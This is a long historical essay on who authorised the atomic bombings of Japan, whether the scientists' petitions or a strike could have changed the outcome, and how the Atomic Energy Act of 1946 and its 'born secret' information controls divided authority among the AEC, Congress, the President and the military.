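Truman let the atomic attacks on Japan go ahead, but no written order from him is known. The written order of 25 July 1945 went to the air force on the authority of Stimson and Marshall, and it covered every bomb the project could produce. Truman first restricted it on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. The objectors in Chicago petitioned Truman, who could have stopped the attack but had left it to others. Their petition would probably not have saved Hiroshima even if he had read it.

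### The consent and the order

Britain had to agree before the bomb could be used, because the consent clause that Roosevelt and Churchill had signed at Quebec in August 1943 was still in force, although the Interim Committee wanted to cancel it. The Combined Policy Committee, which ran the wartime partnership between the United States, Britain and Canada, met at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945 with Stimson in the chair. According to *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945), Field Marshal Wilson announced that the British government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. The committee took note, and the minutes show no debate on that item. Bush was a member, and the British physicist James Chadwick attended as a guest. Szilard sent his draft petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos the same day.

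Burr writes that the air force's top commanders apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city, and they asked Marshall for formal written authorisation. On 22 July Marshall, who was at Potsdam, told his deputy Thomas Handy to prepare a draft, and Groves wrote it. The War Department's *Draft of Directive by the Chief of Staff to General Spaatz* (1945) named Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata in order of priority. The final version dropped the ranking and added Nagasaki.

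Handy (1945), in *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, told General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific, when he could drop the first bomb and ordered him to drop more on the listed cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". So Spaatz needed no new order for Nagasaki, and would have needed none for a third city on the list. The order cites the approval of the Secretary of War and the Chief of Staff. It mentions the President only in a paragraph on publicity, as one of two people who could release information about the weapon.

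Truman knew in advance that the bombs would be used. On 24 July Stimson showed him a schedule for them, and Truman said he was delighted because he now knew when to issue the ultimatum to Japan. He wrote in his diary the next day that the weapon would be used by 10 August. The Department of Energy assumes that he gave the final authorisation, and if so he presumably gave it orally. Prologue Magazine's *Release When Ready* (2005) explains that Truman's handwritten note from Potsdam permitting a release approved the press statement about Hiroshima, not the bombing.

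### After Nagasaki

On 10 August Groves (1945) told Marshall that the next plutonium bomb would be ready about a week early, for use in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman had done so because he found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids".

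Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, contrasts the open-ended order of July with the rule in place after 10 August. Under the July order, the attacks would continue until someone stopped them, as fast as Groves's staff could supply bombs. After 10 August, there would be no attack unless Truman asked for one. He had had the power to impose this condition since April.

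Even then his control was incomplete, because Marshall's note covered dropping the bomb but apparently not shipping it. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023) follows Groves's record, in which he and Marshall agreed to hold the third bomb's plutonium in the United States until noon on 13 August. When the deadline passed, Groves could not reach Marshall or Stimson, and he decided on his own to keep holding the plutonium. Wellerstein distrusts Groves's later claims to have halted the bombing, because papers from those days show Groves pushing to have the next bomb ready as soon as possible.

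Truman was also still considering a third atomic attack hours before he received Japan's surrender, according to Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017). National Geographic (2020) reports that he told a British diplomat that day that he had "no alternative" but to order one.

### What historians make of Truman's part

Truman claimed the decision as his own. In a speech he drafted for a dinner of journalists in December 1945, he called it the most terrible decision a man ever had to make. He wrote that he and Stimson had weighed it prayerfully, "but the President had to decide". According to the Army's history, which Foreign Affairs first printed, there was never any doubt that Truman made the decision.

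Alperovitz agrees that Truman made a real choice, but thinks he made it largely with the Soviet Union in mind. He relies partly on Stimson, who in May called the bomb the "master card" in dealing with Moscow, and partly on Joseph Davies, a former ambassador there. Truman told Davies he was delaying his meeting with Stalin until after the bomb test. By mid-July the Americans were also reading cables in which Japan's foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, sought Soviet help in ending the war. Alperovitz argues that American leaders knew they could probably get a surrender by softening their terms and waiting for the Soviet Union to declare war on Japan.

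There is good evidence that Truman and his advisers hoped the bomb would help them in dealing with Moscow. The evidence that Japan was close to surrender is weaker. Togo's ambassador in Moscow advised him to accept unconditional surrender with one exception, the preservation of the Imperial House, and Togo refused. Burr notes that Togo may have been unable to take a softer line in an official cable, but the cable was what the Americans saw.

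Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, treats the Soviet motive as real but secondary. He argues that Roosevelt's officials had nearly always assumed they would use the bomb, and that Truman inherited the assumption along with the officials. In October 1942 Stimson told Groves to produce the weapon as early as possible so as to end the war, and to save even a single day if he could. On 1 May 1945, before the Interim Committee had met, Harrison was already writing of the short time left "before actual military use". Groves even told Truman and Stimson that April that the target had always been expected to be Japan, which would have surprised the refugees who had joined to beat Hitler. (Bernstein thinks the project was at first aimed mainly at Germany.)

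In Bernstein's account, officials wanted above all to end the war quickly, and the prospect of impressing Stalin gave them less reason to look for another way to end it. He thinks they would probably have reconsidered if using the bomb had seemed likely to damage their plans for the peace. The Franck Report had argued that it would, but Byrnes expected the opposite. Bernstein also points out that Truman could not easily depart from the policies of a revered predecessor whose advisers he still depended on. It would also have been awkward to explain to Congress why a $2 billion weapon had gone unused.

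Burr says Sherwin and Alperovitz both believe that Truman made "a real decision" between forms of diplomacy and warfare. But Sherwin and Bernstein argue that the bombing of Nagasaki could have been avoided if Washington had kept tight control of the bombs instead of leaving delivery to Groves. They think Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to bring surrender. The historian Robert Maddox replies that Japan's hardliners could have explained away a single explosion.

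Wellerstein goes further than Bernstein, arguing in his 2025 book on Truman, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, that Truman misunderstood the plan he let proceed. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, a review by Ross (2026), the book describes a project that ran without the President's input, which was neither sought nor needed. Truman's one real intervention before Hiroshima was to back Stimson in sparing Kyoto. Stimson recorded that their talk on 24 July was about keeping post-war Japan friendly. Truman wrote the next day that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors "and not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one".

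Bernstein and the historian Richard Frank think this diary entry shows either that Truman did not grasp the bomb's power or that he was deceiving himself. Wellerstein thinks Truman meant it, and that he believed Hiroshima was a military base after hearing Stimson contrast it with Kyoto. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* mentions more of Wellerstein's evidence, a sample announcement that gave the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base".

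Truman may not have expected a second bomb so soon, either. The schedule Stimson showed him listed one bomb "of tested type", meaning the plutonium design, for about 6 August and another for about 24 August. It left out the uranium bomb, which was ready at almost the same time as the first plutonium bomb. Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, thinks Truman learned what Hiroshima was only on 8 August, when the Nagasaki attack was already under way.

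This explains the sudden order of 10 August better than the other accounts do, but Truman had received enough information to avoid such a bad mistake. At a meeting in April, Stimson gave him a memorandum warning that one bomb could destroy a whole city, and Truman also saw a paper by Groves that described both types of bomb. However, the meeting lasted at most 45 minutes, and Truman complained that he did not like reading papers. In June, Stimson shared his doubts about bombing cities with Truman. Truman knew enough to ask what was in Hiroshima, but apparently he did not.

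Summaries of the book differ on how small Truman's part was. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, reports the argument that he took no part in the decision to use the bomb. *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026), from the Truman Library Institute, gives him a role, but not the central one. The second account is more convincing, because he removed one city from the target list and could have removed them all. Groves called Truman's part "noninterference", which seems about right.

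### If Truman had read the petition on 25 July

If the petition had been in Potsdam on the day Handy signed the order, Truman could have cancelled or delayed the attack, and Stimson and Marshall could have withdrawn their approval while they consulted him. Churchill could in theory have withdrawn Britain's consent, but nothing suggests that he wanted to.

Truman could most easily have answered the signers by saying that the Potsdam terms, due the next day, would meet their request. He had already written in his diary that he was sure Japan would refuse them.

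The remaining question was whether to reassure the Japanese about the Emperor. On 24 July Stimson had tried to keep a reassurance about the dynasty in the declaration, and Truman had told him that diplomats could convey it later. McCloy and Joseph Grew, the Acting Secretary of State, also favoured a reassurance, but Byrnes opposed it. The seventy scientists' petition did not mention the Emperor, and they were unlikely to win an argument that Stimson, the Secretary of War, had just lost.

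The objectors might have done better by arguing about the target. If Wellerstein is right, Truman was most likely to be moved by learning that the bomb would kill a city full of civilians, because he stopped the bombing within two days of finding out. But Szilard had cut his passage on the annihilation of cities from the final version of his petition. The 3 July draft, which had fewer signatures but included that passage, might have been the better one to show Truman.

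Truman would then surely have turned to Stimson, who could point to the Interim Committee's advice and to four eminent physicists who saw no acceptable alternative. According to accounts based on later recollections, McCloy had suggested at the White House on 18 June that the United States tell Japan about the bomb before using it. Nobody there could answer the objection that it might not work, which was much weaker after the July test. (One biographer of Marshall tells the story differently, with McCloy asking "Why not use the bomb?")

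The objectors had no obvious allies among the senior commanders. Several commanders, including Admiral Leahy and General Eisenhower, said after the war that the bomb had been unnecessary. Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, finds no good evidence that before Hiroshima any of these men opposed using it.

Truman would also have had to consider the consequences of waiting. Stalin had promised to enter the war within three months of Germany's defeat, which meant by about 8 August. Bernstein thinks that softer terms and Soviet entry, together with the blockade and ordinary bombing, might well have brought surrender before the invasion planned for November. But he also cites an estimate that about 100,000 people were dying each week, many of them civilians in occupied Asia. At that rate, more than a million more people would have died if Japan had surrendered at the end of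 October instead of in mid-August. Even if the true rate was half that, the deaths were a powerful argument against delay, and the petition did not address it.

So Truman would most likely have let the order stand. Reading the petition would more plausibly have changed the order's clause on additional bombs, if it changed anything. If he had asked that day how many attacks he was allowing, he might have reserved the decision on the second one for himself, and Japan would have had longer to react to Hiroshima and the Soviet invasion. But the petition did not mention the number of bombs, so he would have had to think of the question himself.

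### If the scientists had refused to work

Officials could ignore a petition, but they could not have ignored a strike. By 1945, a strike in Chicago would have stopped very little. DuPont was running the reactors at Hanford, and two other companies were separating uranium at Oak Ridge, where Groves (1945), in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, counted about 47,000 operating staff that April. A strike at Los Alamos would have been more effective, because few people elsewhere could have finished the work of its roughly 6,100 employees.

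| Date | State of the bombs | What a mass refusal at Los Alamos could have affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1944 | Both designs unfinished; Hanford just starting to produce plutonium | Possibly both bombs |
| Late April 1945 | Uranium bomb expected about 1 August, with no test needed; plutonium bomb still had unsolved problems | Mainly the plutonium bomb |
| After the test of 16 July | Plutonium design proven | Final assembly, and the supply of later bombs |
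| 30 July | Uranium bomb's parts on Tinian; the next bomb's parts leaving San Francisco | Almost nothing, unless the team on Tinian joined in |

The uranium bomb would have been harder to stop than the plutonium bomb because its design was simple and most of the effort went into producing the uranium. Ord notes that the project finished its first uranium bomb and its first plutonium bomb within three days of each other, although they needed completely different processes. A strike by the people working on one would not have halted the other.

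In April, Groves expected a second uranium bomb near the end of the year and another about every sixty days after that. He was counting on plutonium to supply bombs faster. If the plutonium specialists had stopped work that spring, the United States might have had one bomb in August and no other until about December. Hiroshima would still have been bombed, but Nagasaki probably would not have been.

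To prevent both attacks, the scientists would have had to stop work in 1944 or earlier, when most of them still feared a German bomb. That fear ended with Germany's surrender in May 1945, so for about ten weeks before the test they had both a reason to refuse and some power to cause delay. Truman might have noticed even a short delay, since he had timed the Potsdam conference around the test.

Few scientists seem likely to have joined. Nobody at Los Alamos even signed Szilard's petition, and in the Chicago poll only 13% of voters ruled out using the bomb on Japan. Compartmentalisation would have made it difficult to organise across sites. The Army could also have tried to carry on with soldiers and scientists who supported the attack, including Oppenheimer. By the last week of July, the people who could still have interfered were on Tinian, where the physicist Norman Ramsey was deputy head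 of the group preparing the bombs for delivery. They had volunteered to help drop the bombs, or had at least agreed to go.

### Did they lose a say, or never have one?

According to the Department of Energy, the scientists thought that building the bomb gave them a right to help decide how it was used. No one had ever granted them that right, and Roosevelt had confined atomic policy to the Top Policy Group in October 1941, before the bomb existed. The physicists did lose the control they had held over their own results before then.

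The few scientists officials invited to advise in 1945 gained a say over the bomb's use, and they helped the attack go ahead. Officials did not invite the signers of the petition, who therefore had no say to lose, though they did lose an argument.

In an interview, Groves (1963) likewise said that he had "no decision power in the matter", which belonged to the President. He understated his own part, since he had drafted an order that let his staff set the pace of the bombing. But he was right that the President held the formal power, and Truman used it on 10 August. The scientists had no similar power.

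The scientists could have asked for a say in the bomb's use early on, when the government could hardly have started without them. But Roosevelt would probably have refused, and scientists who thought Germany was ahead were unlikely to delay the work to get a say. Rabi, Bacher and Szilard did bargain, but over how the project was run or over money.

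## What did scientists win and lose in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb programme from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians. Manhattan Project scientists had campaigned for civilian control and helped stop an earlier bill drafted by the War Department. It was the first political fight over atomic energy that they won. But Congress divided authority among the commissioners, the President and itself, and gave scientists only an advisory committee, whose advice the commissioners could ignore.

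### The War Department's draft

Lawyers for the War Department were drafting a law before the first bomb fell. On 19 July 1945, the day Szilard handed his petition to Arthur Compton, the Interim Committee discussed a bill by Kenneth Royall, a brigadier general, and William Marbury, a private lawyer who advised the department. Only four of the committee's eight members attended, including the scientists Bush, Conant and Karl Compton.

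Royall and Marbury proposed a commission of nine, including two Army officers and two Navy officers. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall replied that the subject was mainly military, and that Congress would probably act faster if the commission reflected this. Harrison, who was presiding, thought a separate military board could protect the services' interests, as long as the President could turn the whole field over to the military in a war or emergency. Groves wanted some commissioners with military experience, though not necessarily as representatives of the Army or Navy.

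Conant also worried about the commission's sweeping powers over research. He wanted a measurable limit below which university laboratories could experiment freely, and Compton suggested basing it on the energy released. Bush thought the censorship provisions were too broad and wanted the law to allow any publication that did not endanger national security. He also wanted the commission to rely on universities for basic research, so that the bill would not conflict with the one he was backing for a national research foundation. The others generally agreed with Conant and Bush on these points, and two lieutenants from the Manhattan District left to redraft the bill.

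The members preferred to pay the commissioners by the day because they thought salaried posts would attract political pressure. An administrator would run the programme for about $15,000 a year, and Groves argued that the administrator should not need the commission's approval for individual decisions. This arrangement mattered at least as much as the officers' seats, because nine people who met from time to time could not have closely supervised an administrator with that much freedom.

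### The May-Johnson bill

Truman sent Congress a message supporting the revised bill on 3 October, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado sponsored the bill. It kept the nine part-time commissioners, with a full-time administrator and deputy under them. Military officers could serve on the commission, and according to the museum the President could also put them in the two full-time posts if he declared a threat to security.

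The commission would have sole custody of all raw materials, plants, patents and technical information. According to *The Manhattan Project*, anyone who broke the commission's security rules could face ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, nearly nine times Szilard's annual salary as a chief physicist. The museum gives the maximum sentence as five years.

Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge thought the May-Johnson bill would keep the Army in control of their research. Strictly speaking, this was an exaggeration. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the bill also provided for civilian control. According to a photograph caption at the Truman Library (1945), Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, told May's committee that atomic energy was too big for any one agency and that his department wanted to be relieved of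 it. He may well have meant it, but the scientists were judging the bill by who might run the programme. Because officers were eligible and the administrator would be so independent, they could easily have ended up with Groves or someone like him in charge.

The groups at Chicago and Oak Ridge made a better argument in a petition that Szilard gave to May's committee. They complained that neither the commission nor the administrator answered to the President or anyone else for their policies, and that the security rules could hide actions that people might want to criticise. Szilard had just experienced this when Groves insisted on classifying his July petition after its only secret had become public.

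### How the scientists organised

Nobody at Los Alamos had signed Szilard's petition, but on 30 August, three weeks after the bombing of Nagasaki, scientists there founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. They believed their knowledge gave them "special political and social responsibilities beyond their obligations as individual citizens" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Association of Los Alamos Scientists*). In June their director had signed the Scientific Panel's statement that scientists had no special competence in political questions.

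Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge formed similar groups. In November the site associations set up a joint body, the Federation of Atomic Scientists (later the Federation of American Scientists), with a small office in Washington and one secretary. The wider movement had roughly 3,000 scientists, and about 90% of those who had worked on the Manhattan Project supported the federation's mission, according to the encyclopedia article *Federation of American Scientists*. The federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its own *Our History*.

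May helped the bill's opponents by trying to rush it through. He allowed one day of public hearings, 9 October, and heard mostly from witnesses close to the War Department, including Groves and Bush. Bush, who had wanted an all-civilian commission in July, now told Congress that the state of the world called for a strong United States and suitable controls at home. Szilard, Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called the single day a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", and Szilard and others went to Washington to meet members of Congress. May gave way and held a second hearing on 18 October.

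At that hearing Szilard and Herbert Anderson, another Met Lab physicist, testified that the bill was so strict it would keep young scientists out of the field. Urey said it would create a potential dictator of science. H. J. Curtis, another project scientist, said that if he were a foreigner he would assume the United States was "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". New Zealand's Evening Star reported these remarks in *Atomic Energy* (1945). According to Time's *The Guilty Men*, some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

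The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, soon joined the scientists in supporting civilian control. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a Democratic representative from California, argued that Americans needed to know more before Congress acted.

Szilard and his colleagues had argued just as clearly in July, but to officials who could file their papers and forget them. Now that the bomb was public, they could argue in the newspapers, and the decision belonged to Congress, which had to hold hearings and vote. The government also had reason to worry about losing scientists. Time's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world* reported Urey's statement that scientists were leaving for places "where they don't have to go through armed guards". Rabi and Bacher had used similar pressure in 1943 to keep Los Alamos civilian.

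### Why Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence accepted the bill

Three of the four members of the Scientific Panel found the May-Johnson bill acceptable, although *The Manhattan Project* notes that Oppenheimer had some misgivings. He supported the bill mainly because he wanted legislation quickly. The wartime organisation had no clear authority to plan for peace, and nobody knew whether weapons work would continue at Los Alamos, move elsewhere or stop under an international agreement. In *Oppenheimer Replies* (1954), he wrote that he had testified at Patterson's request and had endorsed the bill as "an interim means" of getting from the Army's administration to a permanent one without delay. He was also advising the War and State Departments on atomic legislation that autumn.

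He wrote this while defending himself against the charge that he was a security risk, so he had reason to show how helpful he had been to the War Department. But reports from the time support his account. According to Time's *Terribly More Terrible*, he backed the bill half-heartedly and insisted that total control should not be the "pattern for the future". He also told Congress that gossip among scientists was "the lifeblood of physics", even though the bill he was supporting set long prison sentences for talking.

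Fermi and Lawrence may have reasoned similarly. All three men had spent months advising the War Department and probably trusted it more than their colleagues in Chicago did. Lawrence also discouraged scientists from joining organisations with non-scientific aims, so he was unlikely to join the campaign.

Oppenheimer was right about the delay. The AEC did not take over until January 1947, almost fifteen months after he left Los Alamos, and the scientists' campaign was one of the main causes. But he may have been too confident that the "interim" arrangement would be temporary. If Congress had created a powerful administrator in 1945, opponents would have had to persuade it to take that power away while much of the evidence was classified.

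### From the McMahon bill to the Act

Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill late in 1945. John Snyder, the director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, had given him an analysis of its faults, including how little it did for research on peaceful uses. Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan had already held the bill up in the Senate with a procedural manoeuvre. In the House, the bill got only as far as a committee report, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), which came with minority views. The full House never voted on it, although the museum writes that it "sailed through the House".

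Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. Condon advised the committee, and its members spent much of November and December learning some nuclear physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, with five full-time commissioners instead of the nine part-time ones in the May-Johnson bill. He presented the choice as one between civilian and military control. This description was easy to explain and mostly fair, although the May-Johnson commission was nominally civilian too.

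Groves opposed McMahon's bill. He thought its security provisions were weak and it gave the military too small a role, and he objected to civilians having custody of the weapons. He also argued that the government could get more eminent commissioners if the work were part-time (*The Manhattan Project* lists all these objections).

Then, in February 1946, a Soviet spy case in Canada became public. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with papers about a spy ring. In March the British arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the Canadian part of the atomic project and had visited the Met Lab. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, writes that news of Soviet espionage reinforced Congress's fear that the existing law could not protect atomic secrets. The timing was also bad for physicists asking for more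 openness, since one of the spies was a physicist.

McMahon's first draft left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Congress found it hard to separate the two, and after the spy case it was less inclined to try, so the final Act controlled nearly all information about atomic energy. The delay the scientists had caused gave them time to win civilian control, but it also meant that Congress wrote the secrecy provisions during a spy scare.

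Vandenberg, who had helped to stop the May-Johnson bill, now wanted a larger role for the military in McMahon's bill. He proposed a committee of officers to advise the AEC. His first version would have let the officers intervene in anything they thought related to the common defence. After more protests, the senators limited this to the military applications of atomic energy, and the amendment created the Military Liaison Committee.

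The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946. In the House it went to May's committee, and on 10 July May submitted the committee's report on his rival's bill, again with minority views (May, 1946, *Atomic energy act of 1946*). Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, had to answer the charge that it would give away the secret of the bomb. She argued that the American advantage in weapons could only be temporary, but that the country could keep its lead in research if scientists could share results. The House amended the bill and passed it by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July. A conference of the two houses removed most of the important amendments, and Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

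Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. The federation has always taken a good deal of credit for the Act and deserves some. Snyder, McMahon and Vandenberg's delaying tactics also mattered, and scientists had less influence once the spy case began.

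### The commission

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) took from the Army almost everything it had built. It required the President to transfer to the AEC all atomic weapons and their parts, all fissionable material, the plants, the contracts and the technical information.

The President chose the AEC's five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, and could remove one for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners would all serve two-year terms at first, then staggered five-year terms. They had to give up all other work. The President also appointed the general manager, who ran the AEC from day to day, and the commissioners could only recommend a candidate. These rules made the AEC answer to elected politicians, which dealt with the complaint that the May-Johnson commission would have answered to nobody. The President had to tell the Senate about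 a nominee's experience and qualifications, but none of the five commissioners had to be a scientist.

Congress kept a good deal of authority for itself. It created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, which handled all bills on atomic energy. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". For most of the war Congress had funded the bomb without knowing it, so this authority was perhaps the largest gain anyone made in 1946.

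### The officers' committee and the scientists' committee

Congress set up two outside bodies to advise the AEC and gave them very different powers. Officers staffed the Military Liaison Committee, while scientists and engineers served on the General Advisory Committee (GAC).

| | General Advisory Committee | Military Liaison Committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Nine people from civilian life, whom the President appointed for six years | Representatives of the War and Navy Departments, in whatever number the two secretaries chose |
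| Subjects | Scientific and technical matters in materials, production, and research and development | Anything the committee thought related to military applications, including the manufacture, use and storage of bombs |
| The AEC's duties towards it | None specified | To consult it and keep it fully informed |
| If the AEC rejected its advice | No appeal | Appeal to the Secretary of War or the Navy, who could take the matter to the President |

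The officers on the Military Liaison Committee decided for themselves which matters were military, and they could take a disagreement to the President if either the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy supported them. Scientists on the General Advisory Committee (GAC) had no right to appeal to the President through a secretary, the route that had failed scientists in 1945. The use of the bomb was also among the liaison committee's subjects but not the GAC's. The Act did guarantee that the GAC would exist and meet at least four times a year, which no body of scientists had been guaranteed during the war, but the commissioners would decide how much to listen to it.

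Officers also had a place inside the AEC, because the director of its Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces. Furry had good reason to expect a "very strong military influence" on the commission. He also complained that the AEC had to share all its information with the liaison committee and got nothing in return, but the Act's final text required the committee to keep the AEC fully informed of the services' own atomic work.

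### Plants and materials

During the war the government owned the plants and their products because it had paid for them. The Act made this a legal monopoly. Only the AEC could own a plant able to produce enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. All plutonium and enriched uranium belonged to the AEC, whoever had made it, and the AEC compensated private owners. A company could still mine uranium but needed a licence to transfer the mined ore.

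Under the Act, making or possessing fissionable material without permission could bring five years in prison. If the offender meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death. Passing on secrets with that intent carried the same maximum penalty. Scientists who had objected to a ten-year sentence in the May-Johnson bill therefore got a law with a higher maximum penalty.

The Act was much more generous to ordinary research. In July 1945 Conant had asked for a measurable limit below which universities could work freely, and the Act included a similar limit. A university could own a research facility too small to produce enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. Congress also directed the AEC to support outside research and to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research", though never enough for a weapon to any one applicant. The AEC's research contracts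 could not restrict publication beyond what the law already prohibited. Scientists could get money and materials, but they had to apply to the AEC, which owned all fissionable material.

### Patents

In 1943 Szilard could bargain with his patents, though he got little for them. The Act took that bargaining power away from later inventors. It barred new patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and it revoked existing ones in return for compensation. Inventors had to report such inventions to the AEC, usually within 60 days, unless they had already described them in a patent application.

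Inventors could still hold patents for peaceful uses. But if the AEC declared a patent "affected with the public interest", it could use the invention and let its licensees use it, and the owner could collect only a reasonable royalty. A board with at least two AEC employees considered claims for compensation. Inventors could challenge an award or a royalty in a federal appeals court.

House members had objected to the Senate's version of these rules, and the dispute went to the conference in July. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* reports that Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado defended the Senate's section there in a 90-minute speech. It quotes Byron Miller, one of the people most responsible for writing the Act, who reported that Millikin thought only the Senate's section could protect secrecy and serve the public in a field that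 taxpayers had paid to develop.

The result was close to what Bush's lawyers had sought since 1942, but the AEC did not need a contract with each inventor. Inventors could still claim payment, which was roughly what Szilard had ended up with.

### The President and the weapons

In July 1945 Truman let the bombing go ahead under an order he had not signed. The Act involved the President much earlier. The AEC could make bombs only with his express consent, obtained at least once a year, and he decided each year how much fissionable material it would produce. It could deliver weapons to the armed forces only if he directed it to. He could also authorise the services to make their own.

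The Act did not settle who could order an attack. Congress allowed the President to have the AEC hand weapons over to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defence required, and people often cite this clause as the legal basis for his power to launch nuclear weapons. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, argues that the clause concerns physical custody of the weapons, not permission to use them. This is the more natural reading, because the clause appears among rules on manufacture and delivery. The President's control over use still rested on his position as commander in chief and on the practice that Truman began on 10 August 1945.

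Civilian custody of the weapons limited the military more directly than any other part of the Act, but it did not last. Truman left nearly the whole stockpile with the AEC because his administration feared that the military might use the weapons too early. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces took custody of almost all of them. This required no change in the law, because Congress had left the decision to the President. The Act gave scientists no part in that decision, either as individuals or through the GAC.

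### One physicist among five

Only one of Truman's first five commissioners was a scientist, the physicist Robert Bacher. The chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government's regional power and development agency. Sumner Pike had been on the Securities and Exchange Commission, William Waymack was a newspaper editor, and Lewis Strauss had been a Navy rear admiral. All five were civilians by then, as the Act required.

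The May-Johnson bill might have put more scientists in charge. Groves wanted part-time posts to attract eminent people like Conant, who could have served on the commission while remaining president of Harvard. Under McMahon's bill, a physicist who became a commissioner had to stop working as a physicist. The campaigners supported McMahon anyway, which suggests that they cared more about ending Army control than about putting scientists in charge. They also had no reason to think that scientists close to the War Department would speak for them, since three of those scientists had just accepted the May-Johnson bill.

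Civilian control could still leave scientists dissatisfied. Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, was angry with the AEC by the spring of 1948. He wrote to Lilienthal that the AEC's leaders were reluctant to do anything that very conservative members of Congress or the armed forces might dislike, according to Hewlett and Duncan. A year earlier, he had pressed the AEC through his friend Bacher to send radioactive isotopes to researchers abroad.

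## What does "born secret" mean, and whom did it bind?

"Born secret" describes a reading of the Atomic Energy Act under which an idea about atomic weapons or fissionable material is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if no official has classified it and the person has never worked for the government. The AEC relied on this reading until the agency was abolished in 1975, though its staff almost never used the phrase. In practice, the rule mostly bound people who asked the government before publishing or who needed its clearances, contracts or data. When a magazine refused to cooperate in 1979, the government got a court order against it, but the case ended before an appeals court decided whether the rule was lawful.

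### How "dissemination" became "control"

Section 9 of McMahon's original bill, "Dissemination of Information", gave the scientists most of what they wanted. According to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, the bill promised free circulation of basic science and "maximum liberality" with related technical information. It defined basic science to include "all results capable of accomplishment", but not the techniques for accomplishing them. Presumably a physicist could have published that plutonium undergoes fission, while the AEC could have restricted the method of extracting plutonium from reactor fuel. The AEC could have restricted technical information only within the meaning of the Espionage Act.

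The Senate committee spent almost four months on the bill and became more cautious. One witness quoted by Quist said basic knowledge and practical know-how ran into each other "in indescribable confusion". Patterson, the Secretary of War, complained that the Espionage Act did not clearly stop former employees from talking unless they had a subversive purpose. The Act also did not cover military information that private people discovered for themselves.

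In April 1946, after the Canadian spy case, the senators dropped the distinction and renamed the section "Control of Information", which became section 10. They made the Act's other aims subject to the "paramount objective" of common defence and security. They still told the AEC to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, but only as far as security allowed. In their report, they admitted that the secrets were largely "secrets of nature" that other countries would discover, and that the protection grew weaker every day.

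Some House members proposed going further by barring the declassification of any military information and requiring a unanimous vote of the commissioners for every release. Neither rule got into the Act, but an attempt to send the bill back to committee failed by only nine votes.

### What the law covered

Section 10 created the category of Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the AEC decided it could publish without harming the common defence and security. Congress made no exception for facts already in print or ideas developed privately.

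To convict someone of passing on Restricted Data under the 1946 Act, prosecutors had to prove what the person intended or had reason to believe. People who meant to help any foreign nation could get twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine, and those who meant to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. People who had reason to believe that someone would use the data for either purpose could get ten years and a $10,000 fine. "Any foreign nation" included allies, so passing on data to give Britain an advantage was a crime. Only the Attorney General could order a prosecution.

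By 1953 companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and Eisenhower wanted to share some information with friendly countries. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 but kept the core of section 10.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons data | Manufacture and use | Design, manufacture and use |
| Materials | "Fissionable material" | "Special nuclear material", a term meant to include fuel for fusion |
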